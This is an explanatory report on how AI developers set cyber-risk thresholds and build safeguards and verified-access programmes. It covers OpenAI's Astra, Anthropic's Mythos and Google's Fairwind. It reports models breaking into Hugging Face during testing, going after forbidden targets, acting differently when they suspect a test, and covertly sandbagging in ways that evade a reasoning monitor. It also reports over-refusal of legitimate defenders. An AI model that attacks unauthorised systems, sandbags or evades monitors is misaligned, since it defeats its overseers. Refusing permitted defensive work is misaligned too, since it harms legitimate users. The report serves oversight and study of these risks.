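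Google DeepMind studies how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact cyberattacks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company's researchers worked with experts to estimate what each step of several past attacks cost and how much AI might save. This method has an advantage over a benchmark score because it shows when a model automates only a cheap step and so barely reduces the total cost. But it depends on experts' estimates, which varied widely in Murray and colleagues' studies of expected losses.

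Google also has an earlier warning level, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached, but the model did not reach the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. In April 2026, Google added "tracked" levels for less extreme risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, reports that Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

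Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 versions set formal thresholds for some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but listed cyber operations only as an area for continued assessment. Anthropic could still restrict a model because of its cyber capabilities, but no written threshold required it to do so.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent, including an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 instead limits how often a model may answer requests the company restricts. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The laboratory is a research institute, so the framework does not bind the companies behind models such as Kimi K3.

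| Developer | Cyber threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Misuse safeguards before release; security controls during development |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Builds zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without help, or plans and executes new attacks from a general goal | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified the necessary standard |
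| Google DeepMind | A heightened risk of severe harm, judged partly by the reduced cost of high-impact attacks | Review of a safety case before release |
| Anthropic (2025) | No formal threshold | Continued assessment |
| Meta (2025) | Helps bring about a listed outcome, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected company | No release if the help is significant; no further development if the model uniquely enables the outcome and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
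| xAI (2025) | No level of attacking skill; the limit applies to the model's answers | Fewer than one in 20 restricted requests answered |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Yellow and red lines | Controlled release after a yellow line; suspension after a red one |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) described an emerging consensus among the Forum's member companies on the core cyber thresholds. The companies' frameworks share a focus on automated attacks on well-defended targets. They differ more on what a developer must do once a model reaches a threshold, and halting development could cost a developer far more than reviewing the evidence.

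### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI had expected its models to reach the High level. In December 2025, it told Axios that it was planning as though every new model could qualify, after scores on one set of puzzles rose from 27% to 76% in about three months (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, GPT-5.3-Codex, and it strengthened its safeguards with each later release.

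The events that led to Astra's release began in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The company then stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated its systems better and expanded monitoring. It also deactivated the unnamed research model that had played a key role in the intrusion, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI attributes the pause to the intrusion, in which Astra had no role, though news reports often treat it as part of the response to Astra's cyber skill.

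On 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on which networks and tools the model could reach, and encryption and other protection for its parameters. Anyone who stole the parameters could run Astra without OpenAI's safeguards, so the company had to protect them long before release.

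OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives some idea of the burden these measures impose. Many research tasks were still waiting to move to the new environments, and the company's largest planned training run was on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore continue for about an hour, which is long enough to do damage but far shorter than the eight days OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face intrusion.

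OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said in the same statement that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating. The public version could review and patch code but refused more advanced work such as writing exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. Only a small group of testers initially had access to the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

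Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already restricted the release of Mythos Preview for similar reasons, but that model was finished, while OpenAI also held up Astra's development.

### Anthropic's decision on Mythos

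Anthropic decided in April, without a cyber threshold, to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. It explained in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. It did so because it was worried about how well the model could find and exploit flaws, and wanted the organisations that maintain important software to have time to fix theirs before similar abilities spread.

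Anthropic said it still lacked safeguards that could detect and block Mythos Preview's most dangerous outputs. It planned to introduce new safeguards with a forthcoming Opus model, where mistakes would be less dangerous, and then use what it learned to release Mythos-class models more widely. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 with cyber blocks. The underlying cyber capability was no less dangerous by then, so the release decision depended on Anthropic's confidence in the blocks.

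Anthropic withheld a model from the public for two months although no threshold required it to, while OpenAI took less than half that time to release a model that had reached its highest threshold. A company can therefore be cautious without a written threshold, and reaching one need not delay a release for long. The difference in timing doesn't show that Anthropic was more careful, because OpenAI had been improving its safeguards on High models since February.

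The companies' positions seemed to reverse in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, just before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause as a possible guide for later cases. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards instead of committing to a fixed delay.

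### Did Astra meet the definition?

The Astra system card describes two long tests on widely used software, which are OpenAI's best evidence for the Critical rating. Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and could supervise it but not offer ideas. In one test, Astra broke out of a browser's protective barrier after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra started with an ordinary user's access and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

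This is strong evidence that Astra can work without guidance. But the first Critical condition requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, and these tests covered only a browser and an operating system. OpenAI reports that Astra also found serious zero-days in phones and cloud databases during Irregular's tests. Still, a company that wanted to rate it only High could have cited the fact that Astra never succeeded against a fully hardened target in those tests.

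OpenAI chose the higher rating anyway. The rating may have helped advertise Astra to security customers, but it also committed the company to costly safeguards and a restricted release. So the choice is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't always interpret its thresholds in its own favour.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

After the rating, OpenAI still had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it could release Astra. It has published no number or test that defines "sufficiently". An April 2025 commentary on the company's current framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. It also called the High cyber threshold vague and noted that models might help human attackers enormously before automating whole attacks.

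OpenAI wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards and published a summary. The full report contains details that could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it private, but this means outsiders cannot check the whole argument. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership approved the release.

Some of the public evidence concerns whether Astra would attack systems without permission. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its models were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, and placed forbidden but tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But in an update six days after release, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

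Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, its written reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for Sol. In a similar comparison of Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI tried to allow for this by excluding all cases with visible signs of suspicion, and GPT-6 Sol still did better. That is reassuring, but this method would miss any cases where a model suspected a test without writing it down.

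A model could be rated below a risk threshold it had actually crossed if it "sandbagged", or deliberately did badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, but caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra did this only when instructed, and sandbagging could not have produced its high cyber scores. The concern is greater where a low score leads to weaker safeguards.

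### Disputes over what OpenAI promised

The clearest public dispute began in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group saw no sign of the special protections against model misbehavior that a High cyber rating required.

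OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

The framework's text partly supports both sides. OpenAI's condition about autonomy appears where the framework describes the risks of a High model. The list of required safeguards doesn't repeat the condition, and it includes protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project's reading seems closer to the text, because a reader would expect a condition on a safeguard to appear beside it. As the group argued, OpenAI could have clarified any ambiguous wording before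 the model was ready. California's attorney general would not confirm whether the state was investigating.

There is a similar question about OpenAI's promise to halt development, because it did not halt all work on Astra on 7 August. It continued the work that met its new requirements, which is consistent with the framework if those requirements counted as the missing Critical standard. But OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the document, and in September it rated Astra using the 2025 definitions. According to Axios, OpenAI explained that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

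That is a fair reason to revise a framework, since OpenAI has learned a lot from real incidents. The revision also means the company was still working out its strictest protections when it already had the model that needed them. OpenAI had defined the threshold much more precisely than its response, and a threshold is most useful when the developer has decided beforehand what to do once a model reaches it.

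Another clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The argument for the clause is that blocking a request prevents little harm if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. The clause could matter soon, because open-weight models have no enforceable safeguards and one could match Astra between January and April 2027 if they continue to trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

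### How much outsiders can check

OpenAI expected to earn money from Astra, and it also chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided whether to release the model. Axios notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and thoroughness of such pauses would depend partly on market pressure. He also thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, so the company had a commercial reason to be careful as well as reasons to release quickly.

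Outside testing provides a partial check on release decisions. Irregular tested Astra before release, and AISI examined how easily people could monitor its reasoning. But AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, which are the most relevant to unauthorised attacks. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides when a model needs outside testing, and provides it "when available and feasible". Outside testers can report a problem, but the framework gives them no power to stop a release.

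## Blocks, monitoring and verified access: how the safeguards work

Developers have to let released models help defenders without helping attackers, who may type exactly the same request. They check the request, the user's pattern of activity and, for the most dangerous work, the user's identity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the cyber safeguards on the company's public models as "conservative" and says they block most cyber work. The public can still use those models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. Security professionals who need more can apply to have some blocks lifted, but they have to provide proof and give up some privacy in return.

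### What happens to a request

If someone asks a public model to write a working exploit, several safeguards can stop the request or limit the resulting harm, and one may catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) called this approach "layering in safeguards".

Developers apply the first safeguard before any request arrives, by training the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI began training specifically against cyber misuse with GPT-5.2 and extended this training with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. The training is meant to stop requests that look dangerous in themselves, but it can also take account of the user. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

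The next safeguard is classifiers, automated checks outside the model that sort requests or answers and can block them. Cycode, a security software company that joined Anthropic's programme for verified users, describes two categories of use that Anthropic blocked. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or copying data out of systems on a massive scale, have little or no defensive purpose, and Anthropic blocked them for everyone. It also blocked "high-risk dual-use" work, such as exploiting flaws, but could lift that block for verified users.

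A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer and leave it on for everyone else. Changing a refusal trained into the model is harder and may require a different version of the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its outer safeguards on and 2.0% with them off, because its training alone was enough to block nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The outer safeguards matter more for routine defensive work, which OpenAI says they sometimes block by mistake.

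OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the limits of each access level by comparing how three versions of GPT-5.5 handled requests about a publicly known flaw. The standard version would not write a demonstration exploit and offered defensive help instead. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit for a practice server but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, prepared the live test and tried it on the practice server. The request did not show who owned the website, so OpenAI had to rely on what it already knew about the user.

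Anthropic's Fable 5 passes certain blocked security requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This is meant to keep the stronger model's skill from attackers while still serving legitimate users, who get a less capable answer instead of none if a classifier blocks them by mistake. But Opus 4.8 had cyber blocks of its own, so some of these requests could still fail. Using a weaker model also probably limits the exploitation of flaws more than their discovery, because weaker models can find many flaws but are much worse at exploiting them.

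Some misuse, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests, so developers keep records of what users do. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and a person may then review it. Anthropic requires this human review for verified users by default. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support it, so most Bedrock customers cannot join the verified access programme.

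OpenAI also checks some of the model's actions before they happen. In Codex, its coding tool, a feature called auto-review examines actions that need special permission and can block those that seem likely to be destructive. This guards against both a model that goes too far on its own and a user who wants to do harm. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged security customers to turn the feature on, but did not require it.

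If reviewers find abuse, the developer can restrict or close the account. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw verified access at any time. Suspension is meant to end an operation that got past the blocks, but the attacker may come back under another name.

Identity checks make that harder. To get verified access from Anthropic, an individual must show a passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and business registration number.

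A verified account is also worth stealing, and attackers have already used access keys taken from Anthropic's paying customers. Organisations in Anthropic's programme must therefore use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even organisations in the lowest tier must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individuals with verified access to use a hardware security key, a small physical device.

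### Selling the result and keeping the model

Another way to limit misuse is to give customers a model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt the model directly. If a product returns only suggested patches, its users cannot ask the model for an exploit.

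In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run the scans in Claude Security, its tool for checking code. Large business customers can choose a codebase and receive a list of flaws, with a severity rating and a suggested fix for each. They cannot use Mythos 5 for anything else, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

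The scans give many more defenders some benefit from the strongest model. Anthropic intends them for code that the customer owns, but some risk remains because a list of flaws in somebody else's program would also help an attacker. The scans don't help red teams much, because red teams need to direct the model as a simulated attack develops.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave its first customers for Mythos Preview direct access to the model. When it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it named eleven partners: the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Apple, the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they and the partners could find and fix flaws before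 attackers got models with similar abilities. Anthropic expected them to search their own code, test finished programs without looking at the source code, and run penetration tests.

On 2 June Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few members in the first group. Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

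In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release abilities like those of Mythos to everyone. It released Fable 5 to the public only a week later. The breadth of Fable 5's safeguards makes the release easier to reconcile with that statement. Anthropic wanted safeguards that would stop misuse and still allow legitimate security work, but the two are difficult to tell apart. Fable 5 avoided that problem by blocking dual-use cyber work in general.

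Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The original program was free, had a single level of access, and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Over the summer, these teams could therefore use a weaker model with some of the blocks off, but could use a Mythos-class model only with the blocks on.

Glasswing's 200 members were also far too few, because Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Existing partners move to the highest tier without a separate procedure, according to the South Korean news report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026). The report gives Anthropic's final count for Glasswing from April to July as more than 129,000 flaws. Of these, 33,000 were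 high risk, over three times the number of serious flaws Anthropic reported in May.

Two days later Anthropic (2026) announced help for defenders who lack staff as well as access. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program provides models, threat research and on-site engineers to people who protect the equipment that runs power grids, water systems and transport. A separate service offers open-source projects free regular scans. In August, Anthropic had also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

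### Anthropic's three tiers

All three tiers now include Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which the company does not offer to the general public. The tiers differ in what Anthropic lets customers do and how much it asks them to prove.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, and checking and confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks; developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
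| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| User limit | None by default for organisations; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Required proof | Identity or business details and a description of the work | Also evidence of the testers' skill, record or accreditation | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
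| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication and weekly replacement of keys | Also phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing connections, and background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
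| Forbidden | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

(A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic.)

Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Running a power station or a hospital does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, the highest tier, which is for specialists whose job is to attack such systems with permission. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier receives that tier while Anthropic considers the rest of the application.

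Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. If a company wants to use Claude to protect its customers, it needs separate approval for each product or service. Anthropic accepts applications for "managed services", in which the company's own staff operate the model and customers see only work that those staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products that do not let customers direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products in which customers can write prompts for the model, because an approved company could then give access to people who had not passed the checks.

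Verified users still run into some blocks. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block permitted work while it refines them. Approval also changes only the cyber safeguards, so Claude is no more likely to answer a verified penetration tester's dangerous questions about biology than anyone else's.

### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

Anthropic first gave access to its strongest model to a small group of organisations it had chosen, whereas OpenAI started with checks open to any applicant. In February, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which used automated identity checks for individuals and offered more permissive models to a limited number of organisations. In April, it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for users willing to provide more proof that they were defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful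 cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets access.

OpenAI said it wanted clear, objective criteria for access, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its current rules leave more room for judgement, because OpenAI reviews each request and considers, among other things, how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A well-known security company can show this more easily than an unknown researcher. OpenAI also says that buying its products does not guarantee access.

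By May OpenAI offered three levels of access: the standard model, the same model with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a limited group working on critical infrastructure. The middle level still blocked activities such as stealing passwords, avoiding detection and attacking other people's systems. In June OpenAI let approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks in products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

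Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from frontier models in August. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI then divided Daybreak into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the outer safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber for work that Sol would refuse even without those safeguards.

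OpenAI has since released stronger models and reserved reduced refusals on most of them for Red customers. The table shows OpenAI's current rules.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
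| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A customer with only Blue approval therefore usually faces the same blocks on OpenAI's newest models as a customer without it. In November Shao reported that OpenAI was extending early testing of Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers, which may give some of them more access than the general rules allow. Anthropic restricts tasks but includes its strongest model in every tier, while OpenAI restricts both tasks and models. This difference is important for individual researchers, who can apply for Blue but not Red.

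OpenAI at first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), the company also planned a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. By default, requests sent directly from a customer's software must come from approved networks, so a stolen key would be useless from most other places.

OpenAI also trained this model to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. Riley reports a test like the one OpenAI gave Astra, with tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of them in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no such attacks. Identity checks can't prevent this failure, because the user may be an honest professional who never asked for the attack.

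### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists three groups that receive access first: governments, critical infrastructure operators, and companies whose technology many others depend on. At launch they received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap specialised model, and CodeMender, software that helps it find flaws and test fixes. Google later added the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

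Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* permits dual-use work such as malware analysis and authorised simulated attacks, but only for defence or academic research. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their own security, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must track which employees have access and may not share or resell it.

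Organisations apply through the staff who manage their Google Cloud accounts, so the programme is a poor fit for a lone researcher. Google Cloud customers outside the programme can still use CodeMender with publicly available models. The programme may also help Google sell cloud services, because it gives organisations that want access a reason to become cloud customers.

### A bug hunter, a hospital and a testing firm

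Three imaginary applicants show how Anthropic's rules work. The first looks for flaws in her spare time and reports them for rewards. She can apply only for Defense Access, using a paid personal account. She shows her photo ID, takes a selfie if asked, describes her work and accepts the terms. She should hear back in about two days.

She can then use Mythos to check whether a suspected flaw is real and how serious it is. Anthropic treats independent bug bounty research as her own work, so she needs no further approval if she follows each bounty scheme's rules. But exploit development falls under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. If she wanted to compete for Google's $10,000 reward for exploiting a V8 flaw, she would probably run into blocks at the most important step. Setting up a company would not help her quickly, because a small testing firm without an established reputation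 must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised qualifications.

The hospital's security team also needs Defense Access, because it wants to investigate suspicious files and find out which flaws in its systems matter most. An administrator applies once for the whole organisation, gives its business details and confirms that it has the required security controls. There is no default limit on users, so the hospital could include programmers as well as security staff.

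If the hospital also employs people to simulate attacks on its network, it can apply for Red Team Access for them. It must name the team and its leader, and give the team's approximate size. It must show that it has a serious security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate, and provide its listing in the register for its sector. It can use qualifications, published research or a redacted test report as evidence of the team's skill. The hospital must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If it hires outside testers instead, their firm has to apply.

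A penetration-testing firm needs Red Team Access for nearly everything it does. An established firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence must provide its registration, public information about its services, proof of its testers' qualifications, and a recent client reference, contract or report. It can then give access to up to 75 members of the testing team it named, if they work from company accounts and devices and have passed background checks.

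That approval lets the firm test its own systems but not its clients'. To serve the hospital, it must apply again for approval as a managed service, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. The hospital would then get the firm's report but could not use the model through the firm. If the firm were hired to attack a power grid's control systems, it would probably need Specialized Access as well.

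### What defenders give in return

All three applicants face fewer blocks in exchange for giving Anthropic their identity, records of their work and some proof that they have authority to do it. For the bug hunter, the main burden may be showing her passport. She would also lose some anonymity, which matters to researchers who fear legal threats from the companies whose flaws they report.

Retained data could matter more to the hospital and the testing firm. Files from a hospital's network may contain patient information, and a test report is nearly a list of ways to break into the client's systems. If an attacker stole those records from the developer, the arrangement would have made the client less safe. A customer may therefore prefer "zero data retention", under which the developer doesn't store requests and answers. But the developer then has much less to examine if the customer misuses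 the model.

Developers have begun to look for compromises. Anthropic lets organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models join without retention, but only for internal work. It also plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero retention for its most permissive models, especially when customers reach them through another company's platform. It now approves verified access and zero retention separately, and requires an additional safety system before a project with zero retention can use GPT-6 Cyber.

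The weakest part of verified access is the proof that users have permission to test their targets. Anthropic can check an accreditation in a public register, but it can't ask every target's owner whether they agree to the test. The hospital's red team only has to confirm that someone approves its tests, and OpenAI relies partly on users' legal declarations that their work is authorised. Identity checks and retained records give those promises some force, because the developer can find out what a lying user did and report them to the police by name.

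## How well the safeguards tell defenders from attackers

A developer usually can't confirm who owns the system that a user wants to test, so it has to judge from the request and whatever it knows about the user. It may block a defender (a false positive) or help an attacker (a false negative). Stricter checks usually reduce false negatives but increase false positives. Tests published in 2026 suggest that the newest closed models refuse nearly all clearly dangerous requests, but also many harmless ones.

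### The same request from either side

A request to search a program for flaws can come from its owner or from an intruder. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) advises model developers against relying on what users say about their purpose, because attackers can lie. The researchers, most of them from Irregular, also found that three frontier models refused one request but carried out another that asked for the same actions, because the two had different introductions.

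They propose judging the technical content instead. A developer would consider how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, and how much skill it would take without the answer. The developer would weigh these against how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. This should make decisions more consistent, but an attacker and a defender who send the same request would still get the same answer.

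Anthropic also sorts requests to Fable 5 by content into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. In the high-risk dual-use group, the company says, legitimate and harmful work differ only in who is doing it and with what authority. A request seldom contains reliable evidence of either, so Anthropic blocks this group for the general public. It allows many low-risk dual-use requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems, but blocks "a large fraction" of them as a precaution. It does not intend to block benign work, such as secure coding and incident response.

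Anthropic also uses the form of the software to help tell defenders from attackers. Like Claude Opus 5 before it, the public model Fable 5.1 will search source code for flaws. It will not search compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship commercial software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that people who search compiled programs are more often attackers, who may have no access to the source. This rule is sensible for commercial products but less useful for open-source software such as Linux, because attackers can read that code too.

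### Why most blocked requests may be legitimate

Even an accurate check will mostly block legitimate users if attackers are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a check catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented. Out of a million requests, the results would be:

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
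| Blocked | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Allowed | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |

About 95% of the blocked requests are legitimate, or 21 for every malicious one. The check still reduces misuse, since only about 1 in 20,000 allowed requests is malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 requests before the check. But if the developer treated every blocked user as a suspect, it would nearly always be wrong.

Suppose the developer makes the check stricter, so that it catches 99% of malicious requests and blocks 5% of legitimate ones. It would stop 40 more malicious requests and block almost 30,000 more legitimate ones, or about 750 for each extra malicious request stopped. The stricter check could be worthwhile if one missed request might lead to a disaster, but not if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere.

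The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends heavily on what proportion of all requests are malicious. If 1 request in 20 were malicious, only 29% of the requests blocked by the original check would be legitimate. Wrong blocks also affect some users more than others. Someone who writes ordinary software may never see one, but a security engineer who sends 50 requests a day, each with a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, has a 64% chance each day of at least one wrong block.

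### Students defending a network

An early study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), measured only how often models refused defenders. It examined 2,390 legitimate requests from students who were defending live systems against professional attackers in an American college competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

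The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading system logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of the others. They also refused students more often when the students said they had permission (21.8%) than when they didn't say so (11.6%).

When the researchers removed the statements of permission from refused requests, the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall may be chance, because only refused requests were retried, so the rate could not rise. The models are also two years old, and developers have since moved much of the blocking to separate classifiers. The study is therefore better evidence of how the problem arose than of its current size.

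### CyberDualEval

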